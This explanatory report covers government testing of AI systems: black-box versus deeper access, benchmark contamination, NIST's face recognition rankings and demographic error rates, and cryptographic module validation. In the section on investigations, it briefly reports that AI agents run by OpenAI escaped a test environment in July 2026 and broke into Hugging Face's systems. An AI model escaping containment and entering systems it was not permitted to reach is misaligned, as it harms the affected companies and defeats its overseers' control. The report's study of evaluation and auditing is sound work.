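# Government testing facilities for AI and the black-box evaluation of commercial models

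## What a testing facility does and what black-box testing means

A testing facility for artificial intelligence is a site, programme or institute where someone other than the developer tries out an AI system under fixed conditions and records how it performs. Governments run or fund several kinds. Some are physical places, such as hospitals and experimental farms, where companies bring robots and software that are almost ready for sale. Some are programmes that test companies' software on hidden data. Others are public institutes that examine commercial models, in some cases before release. In many of these settings the developer keeps the product's inner workings secret, so the tester must use black-box testing, which means sending in inputs and judging only what comes out.

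### Why a developer's own scores are not enough

Developers test their own models and publish the scores, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks marked in a set way. A bank choosing between two models, or a regulator worried about one of them, can read only the scores the developer chooses to publish. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for a small daily test of language models, describes how companies publish a model's strong benchmark results and leave weaker ones undisclosed. Outsiders who rerun a published test may also get a different score. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Google reported 71.8 per cent for a Gemini model, while outside researchers measured 65.22 per cent.

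The choice of tests can greatly change how capable a model looks, even when the reported scores are accurate. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company. The model looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to an eight-month-old model on CAISI's own tests, some of which were not public. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's result on one of the reported tests, a set of hard science questions, so the six-month difference need not come from false figures. As a US agency comparing American and Chinese models, CAISI is not disinterested either, so it matters that it committed to its tests beforehand and did not pick them by their results.

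Scores are also hard to compare when models were tested under different conditions. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Only 8 reran the rival models under the same conditions as the new one. In the other 32, a two-point gap could come from the model or from how the test was run.

Older industries have dealt with this by letting makers measure their own products and outsiders check the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of cars in the United States, where manufacturers verify their own fuel economy figures and the Environmental Protection Agency can audit them.

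### Measuring, helping, certifying, investigating

People use the word "testing" for at least four activities, and a good deal of confusion about AI facilities comes from mixing them up.

A testing facility's simplest job is to measure. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST guide, follows the international definition of testing as finding out one or more characteristics of an object by a specified procedure. A test laboratory does this work, or the calibration and sampling that go with it. It may belong to the maker (first party), to a buyer or user (second party) or to someone independent of both (third party). Cen and Alur define third party more strictly, excluding any auditor hired by the company under audit. A test report can record that a chatbot answered 92 of 100 questions correctly, but whether that is good enough is a separate decision.

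A testing facility can use the same equipment and even the same staff to help a developer improve a product, but the developer is then the client. The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities work this way. According to a European Commission text that the Berlin hospital Charité reproduces in *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, they do not replace certification bodies.

In certification, an independent body states, based on evidence, that a product meets a requirement. If the manufacturer makes the statement itself, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps note that regulators generally accept one where a faulty product would do little harm or where they can punish the seller and remove the product from the market. Conformity assessment is the whole procedure. It begins with testing, inspection or audit, followed by the decision and the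 statement, and may include repeat checks on products already on sale. The result is only as good as the standard used. For example, a coffee pot can pass a standard that covers the safety of its cord and still have a dangerous heating element. The EU's AI Act uses the term more narrowly. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines conformity assessment as showing whether a "high-risk" system, such as one that sorts job applicants, meets the Act's requirements for such systems.

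Laboratories and certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an independent body has formally stated that they are competent to do particular tasks. The usual standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Accreditation is not a judgement on any product, and it is of little use for a property that nobody yet knows how to test. The bodies that accredit laboratories declare their own compliance with the standard that applies to them, and they assess one another.

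An investigation starts with a suspicion that something has already gone wrong, so the investigator needs records of past events as well as new outputs. In the EU, investigations are the job of market surveillance authorities, national bodies with legal powers over products on sale. Elsewhere, investigators may need an invitation. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not send queries to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's AI incident reporting law did not apply because it covers only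 a narrow class of incidents.

A regulatory sandbox combines several of these activities. Under the EU AI Act, it is a scheme in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before putting it on the market, following an agreed plan under a regulator's supervision. Chapter VI requires every member state to have one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original text required. The company can ask for an exit report on its activities and results, which it may use as evidence in a conformity assessment, but it does not receive a certificate from the sandbox.

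### How far inside the tester can see

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot uses a language model that the bank rents from a developer through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends text back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay on the developer's servers, and the developer has not published the training data. The bank has added a system prompt, hidden instructions that tell the model to discuss only the bank's products. Both companies may run filters that block certain questions or answers.

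A customer sees none of these layers and gets no warning when one of them changes. The developer can replace the model behind the interface, or the bank can rewrite its instructions, and last month's test then applies to a version no longer in use. A developer may also change a model so much in the weeks before release that outside evaluators will have tested a different one, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

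A tester can learn more about the chatbot when the two companies give access to more of its layers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

With black-box access, the tester chooses inputs and studies the outputs. The bank's tester might send pairs of loan enquiries that differ only in the customer's name and compare the replies. This doesn't require any company to reveal trade secrets. But when the chatbot refuses a question, the tester cannot tell whether the model, the hidden instructions or a filter was responsible. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If one answer in a thousand is seriously wrong, a tester who asks a thousand independent questions has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no such answer (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

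Grey-box access gives the tester some information from inside the model, commonly the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a customer asks whether she may close a savings account early without a penalty, and the chatbot replies "yes". The probabilities might have been 55 per cent for "yes" and 44 per cent for "no". If the chatbot picks its words in those proportions, nearly half of the customers who ask will be told "no". A black-box tester could discover this only by asking the same question many times.

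Some testers get a version of the model with safeguards removed, such as its filters or its training to refuse harmful requests, so they can see behaviour that the safeguards hide from customers. For example, the bank might want to know whether the model can write a convincing fraudulent email in the bank's name. The ordinary version would probably refuse, which wouldn't show whether the model is able to write one. Charnock and colleagues count access to an unsafeguarded version as a form of black-box access because the tester still sees only outputs, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups it with documents and other extras.

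White-box access lets a tester examine the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes on its way to an answer) and train the model further. A tester could then look for signs that the chatbot works out a customer's ethnic origin from her name, even if no single reply reveals this. Only the developer can grant this access, because the bank does not have the weights. The developer could grant what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model but does not let them copy its weights.

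The fourth kind, outside-the-box access, consists of documents and data about how the companies made the system and how they use it. The tester would want the hidden instructions, filter settings and complaint log from the bank, and an account of the training data and the results of internal tests from the developer. This kind of access is separate from the other three, which build on one another. A tester may have many documents but see only the model's outputs. The reverse is common with open-weight models, where anyone can inspect the weights but there is little documentation. Of Türkoğlu's 40 reports, only one disclosed all three of the mix of training data, the amount of text and the computing power.

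*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside testers of the most advanced commercial models often get little more than the interface, at the developer's discretion. Testing time is also short; Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Researchers disagree about whether outputs alone can ever be enough. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors need more.

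### Hidden questions and leaked ones

A tester who sees only a model's outputs depends heavily on the test questions. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92 per cent in an exam, one after working through every question and the other after seeing the answer key. In machine learning, contamination means that test questions, or near copies of them, were in the model's training data and inflate its score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) stresses that paraphrases and translations count too. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect text from all over the web, including many benchmark files and blog posts that work through the answers. The same paper adds that some developers put test questions in on purpose.

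The effect can be very large. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four open models that had not yet had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it continue writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions of the same test with the correct answers, although none of them was in its input. In one programming problem it copied a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96 per cent of one set of programming problems and 85 per cent of a set of school science questions in this way. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions without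 having memorised them, but two of the other models lost less than two points under the same rule.

The usual remedy is sequestered data, which is test data that the tester keeps hidden from every developer. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions one form, in which a trusted third party holds the questions and runs the tests. It also cites an experiment in which the accuracy of some popular models was up to 13 per cent lower on a private imitation of a public set of school mathematics problems than on the public set itself.

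Keeping the test questions secret is harder when the model is secret too. CAISI could download DeepSeek's model and run it on computers it chose. To test the bank's chatbot, the tester has to send every hidden question to the developer's servers, and after the first test the questions stay hidden only if the developer keeps its promises. One of the test sets that CAISI used is labeled "semi-private" because a few outside parties may already have seen the tasks.

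Angulo and colleagues argue that secrecy closes only one of five routes by which an answer can reach a model. If the bank's chatbot takes a hidden exam on mortgage law, secrecy keeps the exam out of its training data. But the model may still have read the published court cases on which the questions are based. It may have trained on news from after the events that a question asks it to predict. It may rely so heavily on the familiar pattern of such questions that it fails when the numbers change. Or it may search the web for the answer during the exam. Not all of this is cheating. If the bank only wants correct answers about mortgages, a chatbot that remembers the court cases is useful, and the score misleads only someone who reads it as proof of legal reasoning. Angulo and colleagues add that an outsider cannot rule out even the simplest leak by questioning a closed model, and the correct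 entry in a test report is often "unknown".

### Five questions for every case

Readers can compare government testing facilities by asking five questions. Who does the testing, and who chose them? What can the testers access, from outputs alone to weights and documents? What data do they test on, and could the developer have seen it? Who sees the results: the developer, a regulator or everyone? What happens if the system fails? A score of 92 per cent for the bank's chatbot would mean little if the model's developer had picked the questions. Even a score of 40 per cent would change nothing if only the bank saw it, or if nobody had the power to take the chatbot off the website.

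## Face recognition: how NIST tests secret algorithms

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000 without asking developers how it works. In 2023 it renamed its Face Recognition Vendor Test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and moved related tasks, such as estimating a person's age from a photograph, to a separate programme. Developers can enter software for two tasks. In one-to-one verification, the software compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person, as an airport gate does with a traveller and a passport. In one-to-many identification, it searches a collection of photographs for the person in a new one, as police do when they look for a suspect among mugshots.

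Romine, as head of NIST's information technology laboratory, told Congress in February 2020 that entry to the tests is free and open to any organisation in the world (*Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*). Sixteen organisations took part in 2013. In 2018, 39 companies and one university entered 127 algorithms, which NIST ran on 26 million mugshots of 12 million people. The best algorithms failed in about 0.25 per cent of searches. Between the two tests, developers had replaced much of their older technology with deep neural networks. NIST could measure the improvement without studying the new technology because it judged all the algorithms by their outputs.

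### One submission from start to finish

To enter an algorithm in NIST's test of one-to-many face searches, a company must sign a paper agreement and post it to NIST with the signatories' business cards. The *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) bars anonymous entries, and NIST publishes all the results under the company's name. A company can withdraw without any record of its participation only until NIST receives its software, so it cannot see a poor result and then keep it quiet, as a developer of language models can with its own benchmark scores. In return, NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information and not to pass it to anyone without permission. NIST may use the software only for the test, and for reruns if someone later finds an error.

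Acme sends NIST its trained model and its algorithm as a compiled library, a file of machine instructions that other programs can run but people cannot easily read. NIST therefore has a complete working copy on its own computers but still treats it as a black box. In a report on one-to-many searches, NIST (2020) explained that it did not describe how the algorithms work because the entries were "black-box libraries".

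Before sending the file, Acme signs it with its private key and encrypts it with NIST's public key. The encryption prevents outsiders from reading the software in transit. The signature lets NIST confirm that the file came from Acme by checking it against a fingerprint of Acme's key on the signed agreement.

The library has to fit an interface that NIST has fixed in advance. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) sets out the C++ functions that a one-to-one entry must contain. After one function has loaded the software's settings, another takes one or more photographs of a person and produces a template, a block of data holding what the software has extracted from the face. A further function compares two templates and returns a similarity score. Acme alone decides what goes into a template. NIST stores the templates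 and passes them back to the library for comparison without needing to interpret them. If the software finds no face in a photograph, it must still return a template that the comparison function accepts, so difficult photographs stay in the test.

The software also has to be fast. Grother and colleagues allow a median of 1,500 milliseconds to turn a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels into a template and 0.1 milliseconds to compare two templates, each on a single processor core. The limit for comparisons was 5 milliseconds until March 2021. At the new limit, one core can make a billion comparisons in about 28 hours instead of 58 days.

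When the library arrives, NIST checks that it gives the same outputs on a set of sample images as it gave at Acme. NIST then measures its speed and, if it is fast enough, runs the full test on a cluster of Linux computers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain the rules for this stage in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the photographs it receives during the test. It also may not contact a server or read anything outside the computer's main memory unless the interface allows it. If NIST catches a library trying to do either, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes all its reports.

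NIST publishes the results under the developer's name and the serial number in the library's file name. The third algorithm from Onfido, an Entrust brand, appears as onfido_002 because the numbering starts at zero. Entrust sent it to NIST in December 2025, and it was in the rankings by 23 January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026). It ranked 178th in a comparison of visa and border photographs, where its predecessor had ranked 289th.

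Acme then has to wait to enter again. NIST allows one submission every four calendar months, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page the agency still updates. The limit saves computing time and protects the test. Developers never see the photographs, but they can learn a little about them from each published score. A company that could enter every day might try hundreds of small changes and keep the ones that raised its score, which would fit the algorithm to NIST's photographs without making it work better at airports. Three entries a year only slow this down, so new photographs help too. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reported that NIST closed the programme in August 2025 to upgrade its computers and add new datasets, and planned to reopen it on 8 September.

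### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Somebody has to set a threshold to turn a similarity score into a decision. The system treats two photographs as showing the same person if their score is at or above the threshold, and as showing different people otherwise. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that the software accepts as matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it rejects.

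Suppose Acme's scores run from 0 to 100. A tester compares 1,000,000 pairs of photographs of different people and 10,000 pairs of the same person, and tries three thresholds:

| Threshold | False matches in 1,000,000 | FMR | False non-matches in 10,000 | FNMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 per cent |
| 70 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 per cent |
| 90 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 2 per cent |

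With a higher threshold, an airport gate lets fewer impostors through but turns away more honest travellers. If 10,000 honest travellers use the gate each day, a threshold of 50 sends about 20 of them to a human officer, and a threshold of 90 sends about 200. An impostor using a random stranger's passport has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through at the lower threshold and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance at the higher one. An impostor who chose the passport of someone who looks like him would have a better chance.

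Developers score matches on different scales, so a score of 90 from one algorithm can't be compared directly with a 90 from another. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST finds a threshold for each one that gives them all the same false match rate, then compares their false non-match rates. The one-to-one ranking uses a false match rate of one in a million by default.

This rate can still be too loose for searching a large collection. If the software compares a new photograph separately with each of 1,000,000 others, it will produce one false match per search on average. The chance of at least one is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000). At Acme's threshold of 70, the average would be 100 false matches. NIST warns in *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results and explanations, that some one-to-many algorithms do not make separate comparisons. Testers can measure these algorithms' error rates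 only by running actual searches.

### The rankings in 2026

The one-to-one ranking included more than 350 algorithms in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics were among the most accurate developers. Iris ID, a newcomer, came 112th in comparisons between border photographs, where its algorithm wrongly rejected 1.08 per cent of pairs of photographs of the same person at a false match rate of one in a million. A developer's place depends on the kind of photograph. A new algorithm from the American company ROC came fourth on mugshots but 14th on visa photographs with the head turned at least 45 degrees.

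NIST has tested many more algorithms than the current ranking contains. NIST tested 728 algorithms from 267 companies between February 2017 and March 2023, according to Neurotechnology, another developer. NIST does not normally run a developer's older entries on new photographs, which may explain part of the difference.

The leading algorithms have become hard to separate on the established tests. In August 2026, Singal described competition as moving towards performance in actual use, differences between demographic groups and difficult photographs (*NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). Singal later reported that the leaders had changed again by September, while the demographic differences persisted (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

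Most of what is known about the best results in one-to-many searches comes from the winners' own announcements. The Japanese company NEC (2026) reported in March that it had come first in four of the eight main categories, including a search of photographs of 12 million people. In August the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the same evaluation. In October NIST began requiring newcomers to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparisons before they can enter the one-to-many evaluation, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

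### Different error rates for different people

An algorithm with a low average error rate may still make many more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019) measured these differences in 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The researchers used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of the person's race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth instead, and limited the analysis to 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

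The rate of false matches often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of false non-matches usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers, however, had low false match rates for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Women had higher false match rates than men, and children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

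Grother and colleagues argue that many earlier studies missed the problem because of how they set the threshold. Suppose one threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another. Researchers who set a separate threshold for each group to equalize their false match rates won't see this hundredfold difference. But an airport gate normally uses one threshold for everybody, so NIST kept the threshold fixed and measured both kinds of error for each group.

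The consequences of an error depend on the use. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, she can try again. A false match may let a stranger into the phone, and in a police search it may put an innocent person on a list of suspects. Most algorithms produced more false matches for African American women in one-to-many searches of 1.6 million mugshots. But the researchers could detect no difference in false matches between groups for some very accurate search algorithms, so the result for most algorithms may not hold for a particular one.

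The Security Industry Association, a trade body, replied that a large ratio can hide small error rates. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a NIST example in which the false match rate was 0.1 per cent for black women, ten times the rate for white men but still only one in a thousand. Whether that is small depends on how many comparisons the system makes. It might be acceptable for unlocking a door. In a search of 10,000 photographs of people from the same group, with each photograph compared separately at the same threshold, it would mean about ten false matches for a black woman and one for a white man.

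NIST issued a second report on these differences in July 2022, with proposals for summarising them. Verihubs, a vendor, cites an example from it. At the same threshold, the software wrongly matched about 1 in 35 pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 or older, roughly 700 times the rate for Polish men between 35 and 50 (1 in 25,000 pairs).

*FRTE Demographics* also contains a table, last updated in March 2025, in which anyone can look up one-to-one algorithms. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then calculates the rate separately for groups defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes, and lists the lowest rate, the highest rate and the ratio between them. These comparisons are harder than random ones because the two people being compared are of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

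These figures don't show why an algorithm does worse with one group. Patrick Grother, the 2019 study's lead author, said in NIST's announcement that the team had not explored causes. He thought the results for Asian developers might reflect the faces in their training data, and called this an encouraging sign that more varied data could help. A researcher would need to know which photographs a developer had used to check that explanation for a particular algorithm.

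### Why outputs are enough for this task

NIST can measure face recognition well without seeing how the algorithms work because the task is narrow, and two photographs either show the same person or they do not. Testers may disagree about whether a bank chatbot's reply is good, since it can be accurate but confusing, or break the law while being polite. NIST now also tests general AI models on hidden data, although the right answer is often harder to define for these models.

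The correct answers in face recognition are also easy to obtain, because government records identify the person in each photograph. NIST therefore knows whether any two photographs show the same person. One photograph each of 10,000 people yields 49,995,000 different pairs (10,000 times 9,999, divided by two), and no human has to mark any of them. With tens of millions of pairs, a tester can observe errors that occur once in a million comparisons, although pairs that include the same person are not fully independent of one another.

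The software also runs on NIST's machines, which matters even more. Unlike the developer of the bank's chatbot, Acme never receives the test data and cannot alter its software after submitting it. This arrangement, rather than any promise by Acme, provides most of the protection against leaked test data. NIST can also run the same file again when it obtains new photographs or discovers a mistake.

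NIST makes this easier by asking for only a small part of Acme's product. The library needs no camera, customer database or internet connection, so the test leaves out much of what determines how well the finished product works.

### The algorithm tested and the product sold

Acme does not have to sell the algorithm it enters. The participation agreement requires only a stable version that follows the test plan, and NIST states that it does not test finished commercial products. Acme could enter its research team's best algorithm and sell an older or faster one under the same brand. The entry could also be worse than the product. The Security Industry Association points out that many entries are at an early stage of development and that weaker ones are less likely to reach the market. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the ranking alone how good the product is.

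The same algorithm can make more errors with some groups because of how they are photographed. NIST explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark-skinned people, and too much light can overexpose fair-skinned people. A camera that nobody adjusts for height photographs very tall and very short people at an awkward angle. All of these problems raise the false non-match rate. In the 2019 study, the pattern of false non-matches differed with the type of photograph. With mugshots, which police take in a standardised setting, they were most common among Asian and American Indian people. With the poorer photographs from border crossings, they were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

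The evaluation does not cover some products because they do not work from ordinary still photographs. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which uses a depth sensor to capture the face in three dimensions. NIST tests face recognition in video separately, most recently in *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).

The people who use the software also make mistakes. In some police investigations, the software has no threshold and returns, say, the 50 most similar faces, and an officer decides whether one of them is the suspect. NIST distinguishes this from automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false matches must be rare because people seldom step in. When the software always returns 50 faces, the result depends much more on the officer's judgement than on the software's false match rate. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people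 vary widely in how well they compare faces, and that some do it poorly, but their own study did not cover this. Romine described a separate study in which combining human specialists with software gave the most accurate identification.

NIST is open about these limits. Grother and colleagues recommend that system owners know their algorithm and test it on their own photographs, perhaps with a testing laboratory's help. An airport that did this would learn how its gates perform with its cameras and passengers. Romine told Congress that people should not think of face recognition as always accurate or always error-prone, because algorithms differ so much.

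### Rankings in advertising

NIST does not approve products or take them off the market, so any consequences of a poor result come mainly from buyers, though these can be serious. Many public and private customers expect a NIST evaluation, and some contracts require one, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. Companies therefore have good reason to advertise a high rank.

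With so many categories, many companies can find one in which they did well. ROC (2025) presented itself as the leading American vendor and the second-best Western provider in one kind of search, rankings that leave out much of the competition. NEC took four first places out of eight, so it did not come first in the other four. Such claims can be accurate and still mislead a buyer. The participation agreement requires companies that use their results to state that NIST does not endorse them or their products.

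A company can also make claims that its test results do not support. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a complaint against IntelliVision, a San Jose company that makes face recognition software used in home security systems and smart home panels. IntelliVision had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of those images, not on millions of faces as it claimed, and that it lacked adequate evidence that a photograph or video could not fool the system.

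IntelliVision settled the case, and the FTC approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025. The company may no longer misrepresent how accurate its software is or how it performs for different groups. It may make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $51,744, according to *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

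NIST's results were already public. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* pointed out that the company's latest one-to-one entry, from December 2023, was outside the top 100 and that its match rates varied between demographic groups. A customer could have compared the advertising with NIST's tables, though only for the algorithm IntelliVision had entered. Checking the claim about millions of training faces required information from the company, because NIST's test does not show how many faces were used in training.

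## Cryptography: testing software against a published specification

NIST also tests the software and devices that encrypt data, through two programmes it has run with the Canadian government since 1995. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program checks whether a product carries out an encryption method correctly. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program checks the product's other safeguards, such as how it stores its keys. Face recognition companies keep their methods secret, but in cryptography the method, or algorithm, is public, so the tester knows in advance exactly what the product should output. A company can keep secret only its implementation, the program or chip that carries out the algorithm.

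### One input, one right answer

Banks, phones and websites scramble data with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST published in 2001. AES takes 16 bytes of data and a secret key and returns 16 bytes that nobody can read without the key. The standard contains a worked example, with each byte written as two characters in base 16:

| | |
| --- | --- |
| Key | 2b 7e 15 16 28 ae d2 a6 ab f7 15 88 09 cf 4f 3c |
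| Input | 32 43 f6 a8 88 5a 30 8d 31 31 98 a2 e0 37 07 34 |
| Output | 39 25 84 1d 02 dc 09 fb dc 11 85 97 19 6a 0b 32 |

In a known-answer test, the tester enters the published key and input and compares the output with the published one. An implementation whose output ends in 33 instead of 32 has failed, which leaves testers no room to disagree about the result. The standard also prints the data at each stage of the ten rounds of scrambling, so a developer can find the first step that went wrong.

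The input in this example is the first digits of pi in base 16, and the key is the first digits of the constant e in the same base. Cryptographers like to take numbers from such constants to show that they did not pick them for a hidden purpose.

A program could pass this one test by storing the answer, so NIST has many more. Some switch on the bits of the input or the key one after another. Others target the table that AES uses to replace one byte with another. Testers can target each part of the program this way because the specification lists the parts.

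### Random inputs and long chains

With a 16-byte key, AES has 2^256 possible combinations of key and input, or about 10^77, which is too many to test. In randomised tests, the tester generates new keys and messages of various lengths and computes the correct answers with a trusted implementation.

Chained tests, which cryptographers call Monte Carlo tests, cover more cases. The implementation encrypts a block, encrypts the result, and continues until it has done 1,000 encryptions. It then combines the key with the last output to make a new key and starts another 1,000. After 100 of these runs it has performed 100,000 encryptions, but the tester needs to compare only the 100 final results, because a mistake anywhere in the chain garbles almost everything after it.

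If an implementation gets one encryption in 10,000 wrong, at random, the chance that the whole chain misses the fault is about 1 in 22,000. If it gets only one in a million wrong, the chain will miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time. Real faults can be far rarer. In January 2015 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed that its function for squaring large numbers could give a wrong result. They put the chance at 1 in 2^128 for a random input on the affected 64-bit processors. A saboteur could also write an implementation that fails only on one secret input. Tests can therefore expose a faulty implementation, but no practical number of them can prove that one is correct.

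NIST runs these tests without having the product. A laboratory tells NIST's server what the implementation can do, such as which key lengths it supports. The server generates suitable inputs, the laboratory runs them through the implementation and returns the outputs, and the server checks them. NIST calls this "entirely black-box" in *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*. Because any correct AES program could produce the right outputs, NIST relies on the laboratory to test the actual product. Only accredited laboratories can use the server whose tests can lead to a certificate.

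Anyone may practise on a second server free of charge. Unlimited practice would invalidate a hidden test for language models, but it does no harm here, because a developer who practises until the program handles every fresh input correctly has built a working implementation.

### What correct outputs leave out

A program that encrypts every message correctly but also saves the key in a file that anyone can read would pass all the tests above.

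The second programme addresses problems like this by examining a cryptographic module, which may be a software library, a chip or a complete device. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes requirements in 11 areas, at four levels of increasing strictness. The areas include physical protection, the handling of keys and control over who may use the module. Each requirement is a statement that must be true of the module, followed by the evidence the vendor must supply and the checks the tester must make. For example, under a rule about erasing keys, the vendor must explain where the module keeps them and how it wipes them. The tester then checks that explanation against the module.

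Laboratories read design documents and, for software, the source code. At the higher levels they also try to break into the hardware. The module must test itself too. It typically runs a known-answer test before it first uses an algorithm, and it stops working if the answer is wrong.

Randomness is especially hard to judge from outputs. An encryption key is useless if an attacker can guess it, so a module needs an unpredictable source of numbers. But a program can turn a fixed starting value into a stream of numbers that passes statistical tests for randomness, and anyone who knows the starting value can reproduce the stream. NIST has a separate validation for sources of randomness. Lawlor (2025) described it as a prerequisite for validating a module in a talk at an OpenSSL conference.

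Black-box tests therefore settle only part of the question even in cryptography, where every output is either right or wrong. The laboratory needs white-box and outside-the-box access to settle the rest.

### Laboratories, fees and the wait for a certificate

The vendor chooses and pays a private laboratory to test its module. Lawlor counted 23 accredited laboratories worldwide, including some first-party ones. Under Cen and Alur's strict definition, a laboratory hired by the vendor is not a third party. As safeguards, NIST accredits the laboratories and reviews their work. After testing, the laboratory submits its documents with a signed letter recommending validation, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*. Government reviewers send back comments, and the laboratory answers them, with more testing if necessary. After a final review, the module gets a certificate number and a place on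 a public list.

NIST charges $16,000 for a new module at the lowest security level and $19,000 at the highest, plus up to $4,000 if the report is complicated or poor. In 2020 the basic fee was $8,000 to $10,000. The laboratory charges its own fee separately.

Vendors pay for validation because US federal agencies that need cryptography must buy validated modules. Under the management manual, agencies are to treat data protected by anything else as unencrypted. A vendor without a certificate therefore loses federal sales, whereas a poor place in NIST's face recognition rankings has no automatic consequence. But NIST lists only the modules that pass, and vendors choose whether to appear on the public list of modules still in process, so a vendor can fail without the public finding out.

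The testing itself takes two to four months, by Lawlor's estimate, but a typical validation at the lowest level takes about a year. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported in January that NIST's last 30 validations had averaged 348 days. One Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the government's list, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a tracking page. It spent 329 of those days waiting for a reviewer, 25 in review, and 23 in comments and corrections.

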